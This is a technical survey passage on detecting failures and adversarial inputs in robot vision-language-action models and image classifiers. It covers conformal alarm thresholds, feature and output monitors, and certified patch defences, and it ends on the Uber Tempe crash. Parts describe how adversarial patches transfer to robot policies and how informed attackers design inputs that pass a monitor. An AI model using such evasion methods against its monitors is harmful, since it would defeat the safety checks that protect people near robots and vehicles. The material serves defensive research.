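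### Setting a threshold for a whole attempt

Most of these monitors set their alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which needs a set of successful attempts but no assumption about how the scores are distributed. In the simplest version, an engineer records the highest score reached in each of M successful attempts and sorts these maxima from lowest to highest. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the threshold is the maximum at position

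⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 50 successful attempts and α = 10%, the threshold is the 46th-lowest of the attempts' maximum scores. If a new successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. Five of those are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or about 9.8%.

This limit applies to the whole attempt, however many images it contains. If the images were independent, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate per image would interrupt 95% of successful 300-image attempts.

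Scores often start low and rise as a task proceeds, so some monitors use a threshold that changes with time:

thresholdₜ = μₜ + bₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of successful attempts at time t. Calibration sets the margin bₜ so that a new successful attempt's score stays below the threshold throughout with probability at least 1 − α.

The guarantee has three weaknesses. It limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also needs enough data, since ten successful attempts can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Most importantly for distribution shift, the new attempt must be exchangeable with the calibration attempts, meaning that reordering them would make no statistical difference. A new room or task can break that condition.

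### SAFE: learning from failed attempts

SAFE reads features from the final layer of a vision-language-action (VLA) model, just before the model turns them into actions. These features combine the image with the instruction and come from well after the vision encoder. The detector learns from successful and failed attempts, with one label per attempt, so training treats every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including steps before anything went wrong.

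One version, SAFE-MLP, uses a small network g to convert the feature vector eᵢ at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and adds these up:

sₜ = Σᵢ₌₁…ₜ σ(g(eᵢ))

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network that reads the features in order and has a memory. Both versions add less than a millisecond per step.

The researchers tested three VLAs: OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST. In LIBERO they trained the detectors on seven tasks and held out three. In SimplerEnv, a simulator built to resemble real robot recordings, they held out one task in four. The table gives the AUROC on the held-out tasks. STAC is an action-based score that compares the overlapping parts of successive plans.

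| Score | What it reads | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π₀-FAST, LIBERO | π₀, LIBERO | π₀, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely action token | Outputs | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Variation among ten sampled plans | Outputs | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| STAC, ten samples | Outputs | – | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| STAC, one sample | Outputs | – | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
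| Nearest neighbour (cosine) | Features | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Features | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SAFE-MLP | Features | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

SAFE-MLP had the best average, but an action-based score did slightly better on two of the four tests. STAC has no result for OpenVLA because OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so its successive plans don't overlap. On the other three tests, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.80 and single-sample STAC averaged 0.74. Results often varied by more than that difference depending on which tasks were held out.

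The comparison also favours features because SAFE and the two distance scores used failed attempts, while the action-based scores did not. SAFE was trained on them, and the distance scores subtracted the distance to failed attempts from the distance to successful ones. Some of SAFE's lead may therefore come from the failure labels rather than the features.

SAFE-MLP's lead was larger on a real robot arm, but it was worse at telling failures from successes. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, and held out three tasks at a time. Its AUROC was 0.87 on tasks it had trained on and 0.64 on new ones. On new tasks, the best feature distance scored 0.60 and single-sample STAC scored 0.38, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that real failures were too varied to share a pattern in the features.

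### Warning without examples of failure

Collecting failed attempts is expensive because they can damage a robot or its surroundings. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds that the collected failures may not include those that new conditions cause. Its method slightly perturbs the VLA's weights and measures how much the actions change, so it needs no examples of failure.

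*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine scores that rely only on successful attempts, in a framework called FAIL-Detect. The paper's own score, logpZO, uses a flow trained to turn observations from successful attempts into Gaussian noise. Each observation combines camera features with the positions of the robot's joints and gripper. The score is the squared length of the noise vector that the flow produces from a new observation, so it avoids the determinant that makes an ordinary flow's density hard to estimate.

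In simulation, the researchers tested four tasks, both unchanged and with the camera raised by 10 cm partway through. In 16 comparisons of accuracy, logpZO ranked in the top three 11 times, while STAC did so nine times and ranked first in four. But STAC raised its alarms after an average successful attempt would have finished, when an operator could have guessed from the elapsed time that something was wrong. STAC also sampled 256 plans at each step, which took 1.45 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

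Xu and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. The reported averages use the best-performing score in each setting, so an engineer who has to choose one score beforehand should expect lower accuracy. The learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the camera features.

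Unfamiliar observations don't always lead to failure, as the comparison of novelty and failure on still images showed. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore raise an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain. Their method, FIPER, measures novelty with two small networks that read features from the policy's own image encoder. One network, g, has fixed random weights. The other, f, learns to reproduce its outputs on successful attempts. The novelty score for features h is

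‖f(h) − g(h)‖

It stays low for features like those in training and tends to rise elsewhere, because f never learned to match g there.

FIPER measures action uncertainty by sampling many plans from one observation and computing their entropy. Variance would be misleading when, for example, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. Its plans may form two tight groups, both good but far apart, which have high variance despite their low entropy. FIPER adds up each score over a short time window so that one odd image doesn't cause an alarm.

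The table gives averages over three simulated and two real tasks. Detection time is the fraction of the maximum attempt length that passed before the alarm, counting only failures the monitor caught.

| Score | What it reads | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observation features | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| FIPER's novelty score | Observation features | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| STAC | Actions | 0.68 | 0.42 |
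| FIPER's action entropy | Actions | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER, both required | Both | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Novelty gave the earliest warnings, action entropy was more accurate, and requiring both scores to signal failure was the most accurate. The results varied by task. When a robot pushed a T-shaped block, novelty's accuracy was barely better than guessing (0.55), and combining the scores did no better than action entropy alone (0.71). When it pushed a chair, each score alone reached 0.80, and the combination reached 0.96. When it folded a rope into a pretzel, waiting for both scores raised accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.85 and delayed the alarm from 13% to 33% of the maximum episode length.

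In its headline result, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful attempts, using a time-varying threshold that the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. With a threshold that the guarantee covers, false alarms fell to 16% of successes, but the monitor caught only 72% of failures and took until 47% of the maximum attempt length to catch them. Raising an alarm when either score was high, with the time-varying threshold, caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successes. For the two real tasks, Römer and colleagues calibrated on ten successful attempts, which is too few for most of the false-alarm targets they used (1% to 10%).

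### Features against actions in newer VLAs

FIPER's policies were small and each performed one task. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on two large VLAs, X-VLA and π₀.₅, again without failure examples. Its feature score is the Mahalanobis distance of the last-layer features, with a separate mean and covariance for each position in the planned sequence. Both VLAs generate actions by refining random noise, which also affects the features, so the monitor uses the same fixed noise for every image to ensure that only the observation can change the score. The action score measures how much successive plans differ in the gripper's position, relative to the speed of movement, and smooths the result over time. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score is too high.

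The next table shows averages on LIBERO-Plus, which adds changes such as new lighting and camera positions to LIBERO. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures caught. The area under the precision–recall curve summarises both; higher is better. Penalised detection time counts a missed failure as taking the full attempt to detect; lower is better.

| Score | X-VLA: precision–recall | X-VLA: detection time | π₀.₅: precision–recall | π₀.₅: detection time |
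|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Plan consistency | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Either one | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Action entropy, 32 samples | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| STAC, 32 samples | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that feature distance warns earlier and plan consistency more accurately. That holds for X-VLA, but on π₀.₅ plan consistency was better on both measures. They also call the combination the only method that was reliable across tasks, but on six real tasks with both VLAs, the average area was 0.89 for plan consistency alone, 0.86 for the combination and 0.82 for feature distance. Feature distance was more useful when a robot repeated the same unsuccessful movement or fell back on a default one, since its plans then looked consistent. Neither score is suited to detecting when a robot smoothly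 carries out the wrong instruction. The monitor added one to three milliseconds to each round of planning.

Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, trained feature and action detectors on the same failure examples, which none of the comparisons above did. They recorded 1,400 attempts by OpenVLA under seven kinds of change, such as a moved camera or reworded instruction, and trained every detector on nine tasks to predict failures on the tenth. After 60 actions, the feature detector SAFE-MLP reached an AUROC of 0.806, and *ActProbe* (2026), which uses the size and consistency of the robot's actions, reached 0.813. SAFE's advantage over action detectors disappeared when both had the same training data.

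Zhu and colleagues' own detector combines simple statistics about the actions, VLA features averaged over time, and a guess at the kind of change. Its AUROC was 0.850, which fell to 0.834 without the action statistics and to 0.791 without the features. The features contributed more than the action statistics, but those statistics were only 14 numbers, and ActProbe's recurrent network extracted more useful information from actions than those numbers captured.

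Their data also show that novelty and failure are only loosely connected. The robot failed in 27.5% of attempts when the layout was changed and 77.5% when the camera was moved. Every kind of change produced both successes and failures. The detector's classification of the change, used alone, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.674.

### What a probe inside OpenVLA found

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) examines whether OpenVLA's activations change in the steps just before a failure. OpenVLA attempted five LIBERO tasks 20 times each, first with ordinary images and then with a black rectangle covering part of the view. The rectangle cut its success rate from 57% to 17%.

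At each step, the researchers recorded the activations at one layer of OpenVLA's language model. They fitted a probe, a linear classifier, to distinguish steps shortly before a failure from other steps. For comparison, they slightly jittered an image several times and measured how much the resulting actions varied, which is called action disagreement. The table shows how well each monitor ranked the steps within failed attempts.

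| Monitor | Change to the images | AUROC | Precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, layer 8 | Black rectangle | 0.952 | 0.229 |
| Probe, layer 10 | Black rectangle | 0.801 | 0.092 |
| Probe, layer 16 | Black rectangle | 0.972 | 0.352 |
| Action disagreement | Black rectangle | 0.496 | – |
| Probe, layer 16, not refitted | Shaking camera | 0.689 | 0.062 |

The monitor's precision–recall area is only 0.352, despite an excellent AUROC of 0.972, because few steps come just before a failure. Suppose 3% of steps do, and a threshold catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Only about a third of the flagged steps would then come just before a failure.

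The same problem appeared when Mahato and Ren turned the scores into warnings. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on unaltered images and started a warning when two consecutive scores exceeded it. The layer-16 probe gave 3.32 warnings per attempt on these images. Some may have been correct, because OpenVLA failed in 43% of such attempts in the main test, but one correct warning per failure would account for only 0.43 of the 3.32. Mahato and Ren also set the threshold using the same attempts on which they counted warnings, so new attempts could produce more.

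The 0.972 is hard to interpret because the researchers fitted and tested the probe on the same tasks, with the same starting states and random seed. The probe may have detected a familiar attempt, or how far the task had progressed, instead of an approaching failure. Its training labels covered the 20 steps before each failure, but its test labels covered only 15. Simple automatic rules set the failure times, for example when the robot had stopped approaching its target, and nobody checked those times by hand. Mahato and Ren say the result shows that steps before a failure can be separated from other steps in hindsight. They did not test prediction on new attempts.

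The shaking-camera result is more informative because the probe had not trained on that kind of image. Its AUROC of 0.689 is above chance, so the probe responds to more than the black rectangle. But these attempts also shared the original tasks, starting states and seed, and the probe could be responding to poor image quality in general. A third test altered the colours but caused no failures, so it couldn't measure how well the probe detects them.

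The study provides little evidence about monitoring the vision encoder. OpenVLA passes images through two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and then to a language model, and the probe read three of the language model's 32 layers. It read them while OpenVLA was generating the last part of an action, so the activations could contain information about the action as well as the image. FAIL-Detect and FIPER test encoder monitoring more directly because they read camera features before the policy chooses an action.

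The comparison with actions is also narrow, since it covers only one action score on these five tasks. That score, which measures action disagreement under small image changes, did no better than chance (0.496). Other ways of reading the actions may work much better. ActProbe, for example, predicted OpenVLA's failures about as well as SAFE did.

### How early is early enough?

A long average lead time can be a bad sign, because a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every attempt would have the longest. Mahato and Ren ran their monitors on the partly covered images, replacing the robot's action with a dummy one during each warning. The layer-16 probe gave an average lead time of 182 steps, while a cruder monitor at the same layer ranked the steps much less accurately but had a lead time of 375 steps. The probe had learned to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure, so warnings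 hundreds of steps ahead were probably false alarms that happened to come before a failure.

Measuring lead time properly requires knowing when each attempt went wrong. *SAFE* had people watch recordings and mark when they would have taken over. SAFE-MLP often raised its alarm before that moment. In one simulated test with π₀-FAST, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so those alarms must have reflected the task or the starting scene more than any mistake. They could still be useful, because an operator can change the scene before the robot touches anything.

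Some failures have no clear beginning. A robot may keep missing an object until time runs out, or make steady progress but too slowly to finish in time. The human annotators marked the failure in the slow attempts at the end, and a monitor has little to detect before then.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used marked failure times in training as well as testing. They argue that images from after a failure, such as a cup already on the floor, teach a detector to recognise past failures, so their method, VLA-TuG, discards everything after the failure begins. At the same false-alarm rates, it improved a measure of early detection on new tasks by up to 30% over the best previous learned detector. It also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp, which could help in choosing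 a response.

Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes no later than the failure, so an "early" alarm may leave no time to react. The robot's planning cycle can reduce the warning time further. If a robot carries out ten actions at 20 per second before planning again, a monitor that reads the policy's features gets new ones only every half-second. An arm moving at 30 cm per second travels 15 cm between checks, and it would travel farther while stopping.

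If an alarm stops the robot, a single false alarm can interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded. In Zhu and colleagues' test, 12.5% of the attempts that later succeeded had a score above the threshold at the 60th action, but 50.7% had crossed it at least once by then. Checking only at a fixed moment therefore shows far fewer false alarms than a monitor would raise in continuous use.

### When the guarantee lapses

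Xu and colleagues tested conformal thresholds in changed environments. Raising the camera in simulation did little harm, and thresholds from ordinary attempts still worked. On the real robot, the researchers crumpled a towel that the robot had to fold and placed an unfamiliar spatula beside it. In another task, they gave the robot a green towel to wipe up a spill, after training it only with white and grey ones. The robot sometimes succeeded, but the original thresholds for several of the scores flagged nearly every attempt. The successful attempts were often slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some may have deserved an alarm.

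New tasks can also cause more false alarms. SAFE set its thresholds using successful attempts at familiar tasks, then applied them to new tasks. On three of its five benchmarks, the share of successful attempts without an alarm fell below the promised level. None of the competing scores reached that level on every benchmark either.

Recalibrating on successful attempts from the new setting generally helped in Xu and colleagues' experiments. But the robot must first work there without a valid threshold, and successful attempts will be slow to collect if it rarely succeeds. *SAFECAST* (2026) instead reruns the VLA before the setting changes, with distracting objects added to the scene or with altered instructions, and includes these attempts in both training and calibration. This improved on SAFE in simulation and on real robots, but engineers must anticipate roughly what will change.

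VLA-TuG extends the guarantee to cover missed failures. Its calibration uses both failed and successful attempts to search for a threshold that meets two targets with high probability, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate. A run counts as certified if calibration finds such a threshold. Under the original conditions, both targets held in every certified run, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for other detectors. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, depending on the test, and in at most 21% for the other detectors.

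## Can feature monitoring detect adversarial inputs?

Feature monitors detect many adversarial inputs, but mainly when the attacker has ignored the monitor. Unlike fog, an attacker can adapt to the monitor by looking for a change to the input that makes the network err but that the monitor accepts.

AUROC and FPR95 describe performance on typical inputs, but an informed attacker needs only one input that gets through. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of altered road signs. An attacker who has a copy of the monitor and tests 100 designs, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, has a 99% chance of finding at least one that passes.

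### Faint changes, patches and altered signs

Some attacks change every pixel slightly, for example by at most 4 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. People usually can't see the difference. The attacker normally needs access to the digital image, so for a robot these attacks are mostly a risk if someone has already broken into its software.

A patch attack can completely change one small region of an image while leaving the rest alone. An attacker can print the patch and leave it where the camera will see it. Stickers on a road sign work in a similar way. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested two printed bars attached to a real "Speed Limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of its surface. Four ordinary networks each classified photographs taken from four distances and were correct in 6 of 16 cases. A new training method raised this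 to 12 of 16. The farthest photograph was taken from under five metres, but a car needs to read signs from much farther away. The paper leaves attacks by someone with direct access to the network for future work.

### Why features might reveal an attack

An attack can change a classifier's label without giving the image the features of a genuine member of the new class, so the altered image may get a confident label even though its features are unlike any in training.

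Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked for such images by measuring how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In m dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2ᵐ. If doubling the radius around a feature vector raises the number of neighbours from 10 to 40, the data there are locally two-dimensional. If it raises the number to 160, they are four-dimensional. With rᵢ as the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours, the estimate is

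local intrinsic dimensionality = −1 / [(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ)]

Normal images vary in relatively few ways, so their features should have a low local dimensionality. An attack can push an image in directions in which normal images don't vary, which should raise the local dimensionality. In one illustration, a normal and an adversarial point had the same number of neighbours at the same average distance, but the estimated dimensionality was 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

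Ma and colleagues computed this estimate of local dimensionality at every layer and trained a simple classifier on the results to separate attacked images from normal and randomly noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 82.4% for a simple one-step attack and 98.9% for the strongest attack tested. An output measure, based on how much predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off, reached 70.5% and 91.4% for the same attacks. Local dimensionality separated the images best at the softmax layer, so this detector also used the network's outputs.

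Lee and colleagues designed their many-layer Mahalanobis detector to detect attacks as well as natural novelty. For attacks, they used normal and attacked images to learn how much weight to give each layer. The table compares the detector's AUROC with that of local dimensionality on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show results for detectors trained on only one attack, a one-step method called FGSM.

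| Attack | Local dimensionality, attack known | Mahalanobis, attack known | Local dimensionality, attack new | Mahalanobis, attack new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM (repeated small steps) | 96.3% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool (close to the smallest change that works) | 88.5% | 91.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| CW (optimised change) | 82.2% | 95.8% | 77.5% | 93.9% |

These attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. Ma and colleagues also tried one attack that took their detector into account, and it failed on at least 95.7% of images. But *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) reports that attackers who knew about such detectors have since defeated many of them.

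### Features and outputs on the same attacks

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 feature and output scores against attacks that, again, weren't designed to evade the detector. The table gives the AUROC for six of these scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. PGD changes the image in many small steps. Its patch version changes only a randomly placed square, but can change the pixels there completely.

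| Score | What it reads | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD | PGD patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Outputs | 70.5% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 22.2% |
| Energy | Outputs | 74.4% | 63.8% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| ViM | Both | 71.3% | 59.9% | 5.2% | 24.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | Features | 68.4% | 58.1% | 55.7% | 48.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Features | 73.3% | 65.1% | 95.2% | 51.0% |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 52.9% | 49.2% | 99.95% | 90.0% |

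The Mahalanobis distance detected PGD almost perfectly, while nearly every attacked image had output scores that looked more normal than those of the clean images. PGD keeps altering the image after the predicted label has changed, which makes the network extremely confident in the wrong answer. Similarly, the point (6, 0) in the earlier two-feature example has higher confidence than ordinary points, but its features are farther from the training data.

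An AUROC of 0.1% also means that the outputs clearly distinguished PGD inputs from clean ones, but the energy score ranked them in the wrong order. A monitor that flagged unusually low energy would have reached 99.9% on PGD but done worse than chance on FGSM and DeepFool, so an engineer would need alarms for both extremes.

The Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance at detecting FGSM and DeepFool attacks, although they changed the network's answer on 93% and 100% of images, respectively. Output scores detected these attacks somewhat better, but still poorly. Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 scores inadequate and said only the two Mahalanobis variants achieved partial detection.

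### Tramèr's theorem

A detector can refuse to answer instead of having to classify an attacked image correctly. Tramèr proved that, for faint changes to the image, this advantage is smaller than it seems.

The theorem treats the network and its monitor as one detector that either labels an image or rejects it. The detector is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of x. Distance could be, for example, the largest change to any pixel. A classifier cannot reject images, so it is robust only if it correctly labels every image within ε of x.

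Suppose a detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker changes x into an image a that is at most ε/2 away. A classifier can recover the correct label as follows:

1. Run the detector on a. If it accepts the image, use its label. This label is correct because a is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects a, search all images within ε/2 of a for one that it accepts. The search must succeed, because x itself is within that distance and the detector accepts x.
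3. Use the label of whichever image b the search finds. The distance from x to b is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so the detector's label for b is also correct.

The new classifier is therefore robust on x at distance ε/2. It makes no more errors than the detector, on clean images or under attack, and needs no extra training data. The search in step 2 could take an impractically long time, so the classifier is useful mainly for checking claims about detectors. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a slow detector that is robust at ε.

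For example, suppose a detector is 90% accurate on CIFAR-10 against any change of up to 8/255 per pixel, counting rejections of attacked images as correct. The theorem then gives a classifier that is 90% accurate against changes of up to 4/255. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached about 79%, so the detector's result would imply a major advance in classification, where progress had been slow.

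Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any then known. Lee and colleagues reported figures that implied at least 81% accuracy on images altered by an amount at which the best classifier reached 59%. For local intrinsic dimensionality on handwritten digits, the corresponding figures were 99% and 72%. Another detector's results covered changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit.

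The theorem doesn't prove these results wrong, because a slow classifier might be much more robust than a fast one, although Tramèr knew of no way to achieve this. The more likely explanation is that most of the studies tested only a few fixed attacks, while the theorem concerns every possible attack within the distance. A large reported gain in detecting faint changes is therefore weak evidence of security unless the researchers also tried hard to defeat their own detector. This applies equally to feature and output monitors.

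Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. One classifier had a proved accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector had a proved accuracy of 37% against changes up to twice as large.

The theorem doesn't cover patches, because step 3 fails when distance is measured by the size of the altered region. If x and a differ only in a small patch in one corner, and a and b differ only in a small patch in the opposite corner, then x and b differ in both corners, and no single small patch covers both.

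### Detecting patches on robots

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) compares feature and output monitors on robot policies. The attacker designs a patch using a public vision-language-action model (VLA), then uses it against a robot running a fine-tuned version of that model. Such patches can work on tasks the attacker has never seen.

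The feature monitor was the nearest-neighbour score. The output monitor, despite being called Feature Squeezing, measures how much the predictions change after simple alterations to the image. The researchers' own method also uses the robot's joint sensors, which a patch can't affect:

1. It calculates where the arm should appear in the image from the joint positions, the arm's shape and the camera's calibration.
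2. It scores the encoder's features for each small region of the image by whether they are closer, in Mahalanobis distance, to typical robot features or to typical background features.
3. It measures how far the regions that look like the robot lie from the arm's calculated position, and raises an alarm if the distance is too large.

The check works because the patches that transferred between tasks either made the encoder respond as if there were a second robot or kept it from detecting the real one. The table gives the average AUROC over four groups of LIBERO tasks. The second-arm attack adds a natural-looking robot arm to the image.

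| Policy and attack | Nearest neighbour | Feature Squeezing | Robot-position check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, seven patches | 97.0% | 91.9% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA, second arm | 78.1% | 53.3% | 97.4% |
| π₀, one damaging patch | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| π₀, two weaker patches | 99.9% | 63.9% | 99.2% |
| π₀, second arm | 71.3% | 62.1% | 95.0% |

The feature score did better than the output score in every row, but the fourth row overstates its advantage. π₀ often still finished its task under the two weaker patches, so they may have changed its predictions too little for an output monitor to detect. On OpenVLA, where all seven patches reduced success to 10% or less, the gap was about five points. The feature score was also less consistent on OpenVLA. In the hardest group of tasks for each patch, its AUROC fell as low as 78.9%, while the output score's never fell below 86.8%.

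On a real robot arm, a patch cut successful attempts from 19 out of 20 to 5 out of 20. The robot-position check detected the patch in all 20 attacked attempts. The method then made the encoder ignore the suspicious regions, and the robot succeeded in 16. The check also worked in simulation when lighting and backgrounds changed, with an AUROC above 90% in every test.

Wang and colleagues also tested patches designed with full knowledge of the check. The harder a patch was to detect, the less it disrupted the robot, until it had no more effect than random noise. This is encouraging, but the check's designers ran the test themselves, on one VLA and one group of tasks. They acknowledge that the check would miss an attack that changed how the VLA represents an object but not how it represents the robot. The method also suits robot arms better than cars, because a car's forward cameras show little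 of the car itself.

Other patch detectors look for visual traces of the patch. *SpaNN* (2025) tracks how clusters of strongly active neurons in an early layer change as the threshold for "strongly active" rises. It detected attacks with at least 96.6% accuracy in image classification and 86.1% in object detection. But detectors that learn from examples can struggle with new patch designs. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) warns that high accuracy on familiar patches can give "a false sense of security". Even its most successful detectors had average accuracies as low as 82% to 85% on types of patch left out of training.

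Detection speed also matters, because a patch can do lasting harm before the monitor raises an alarm. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) points out that a robot may have moved itself or nearby objects by the time the patch is gone, and must continue from those new positions.

### Defences with proved guarantees

Some defences can provably stop any patch up to a certain size from changing the classifier's output, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies one such defence, PatchCleanser, to German road signs. PatchCleanser reruns the classifier with a square mask over part of the image, in each of 36 positions chosen so that at least one completely hides any patch within the size limit.

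The guarantee applies to an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. When a patch is present, the mask that hides it gives the correct label, and adding any second mask doesn't change that label. If another mask gives a wrong label, adding the mask that hides the patch corrects it. The defence can therefore identify the correct label by checking which one stays the same under every second mask.

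With an ordinary ResNet-50, the guarantee covered only 4.8% of test images, because a mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the number. Saxena and colleagues trained the network on masked signs, which raised coverage to 60.0%. Accuracy under actual patch attacks rose from 74.6% to 85.7%, while accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

The study used only digital patches. Its guarantee covers a single square patch filling at most 2.4% of the image, so it would not cover the two bars on the real speed-limit sign. Checking all the combinations also takes 666 runs of the network per image, which is a lot of computation for a moving car.

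*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to robot actions. Two masked images rarely produce exactly the same planned movement, so CertVLA accepts a plan if the movement stays within a calibrated tolerance whichever second mask is applied. It guarantees that an accepted plan is close to one the VLA would have produced with the patch hidden. The robot may still fail the task, since hiding part of the scene can itself cause a mistake.

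With the defence, robots under patch attack completed 84% to 94% of tasks across four VLAs in simulation. They succeeded with the guarantee holding throughout in 62% to 94% of attempts. In ten attempts on a real robot, a patch reduced success from 90% to 40%. The defence raised it to 60%, but only 30% of attempts both succeeded and kept the guarantee. The main results used a tolerance that allowed up to half of clean attempts to lose the guarantee. Certifying a single plan with 64 masks, one of the settings tested, takes at least 64 runs of the VLA.

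Both defences compare outputs under different masks instead of measuring feature distances. Output-based methods can therefore offer protection that the feature scores in these studies can't, but they need much more computation.

### Two kinds of attacker

*An attacker unaware of the monitor* might reuse a patch from the internet or design one against a public model. Feature monitoring is worth having against such an attacker because it detected the robot patches better than output monitoring did, and PGD attacks far better than standard output scores did. It shouldn't replace output monitoring, because the Mahalanobis distance missed FGSM and DeepFool attacks that output scores partly detected.

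An attacker who knows the monitor can design an input to pass it, so a high AUROC on fixed attacks is little evidence of security. None of the feature scores tested here has a proven guarantee, and Tramèr's theorem implies that detection of faint changes is unlikely to improve much without similar progress in classification. Masking gives firm protection against patches within its size limit. Comparing features with joint sensors is promising but needs independent testing. An engineer who expects informed attackers shouldn't rely on a feature monitor alone.

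## What do driving incidents suggest a feature monitor could have caught?

Crash investigations show what cars encountered on the road, whereas the unfamiliar images in a benchmark are chosen by researchers. Some investigations also include a detailed log of the perception system's output. For each incident below, this section considers what was unusual in the input, what the perception system reported, how much time remained, and whether an alarm from a feature monitor would plausibly have helped.

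The answers to the last question are counterfactual judgements. Testing them would require replaying the recorded sensor data through a monitor with a threshold fixed in advance, and the public records of these incidents describe no such replay. Judging a monitor only by past crashes also makes it look better than it is, because a monitor that raised an alarm constantly would have "caught" every one.

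### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was going about 44 mph (71 km/h) with a human operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed what the driving software reported.

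| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
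| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane, and that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the software no longer used positions recorded before the change. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently labelled the person a pedestrian, and it never gave this woman that label. For more than four seconds, it detected her walking towards the car's lane without predicting that she would enter it.

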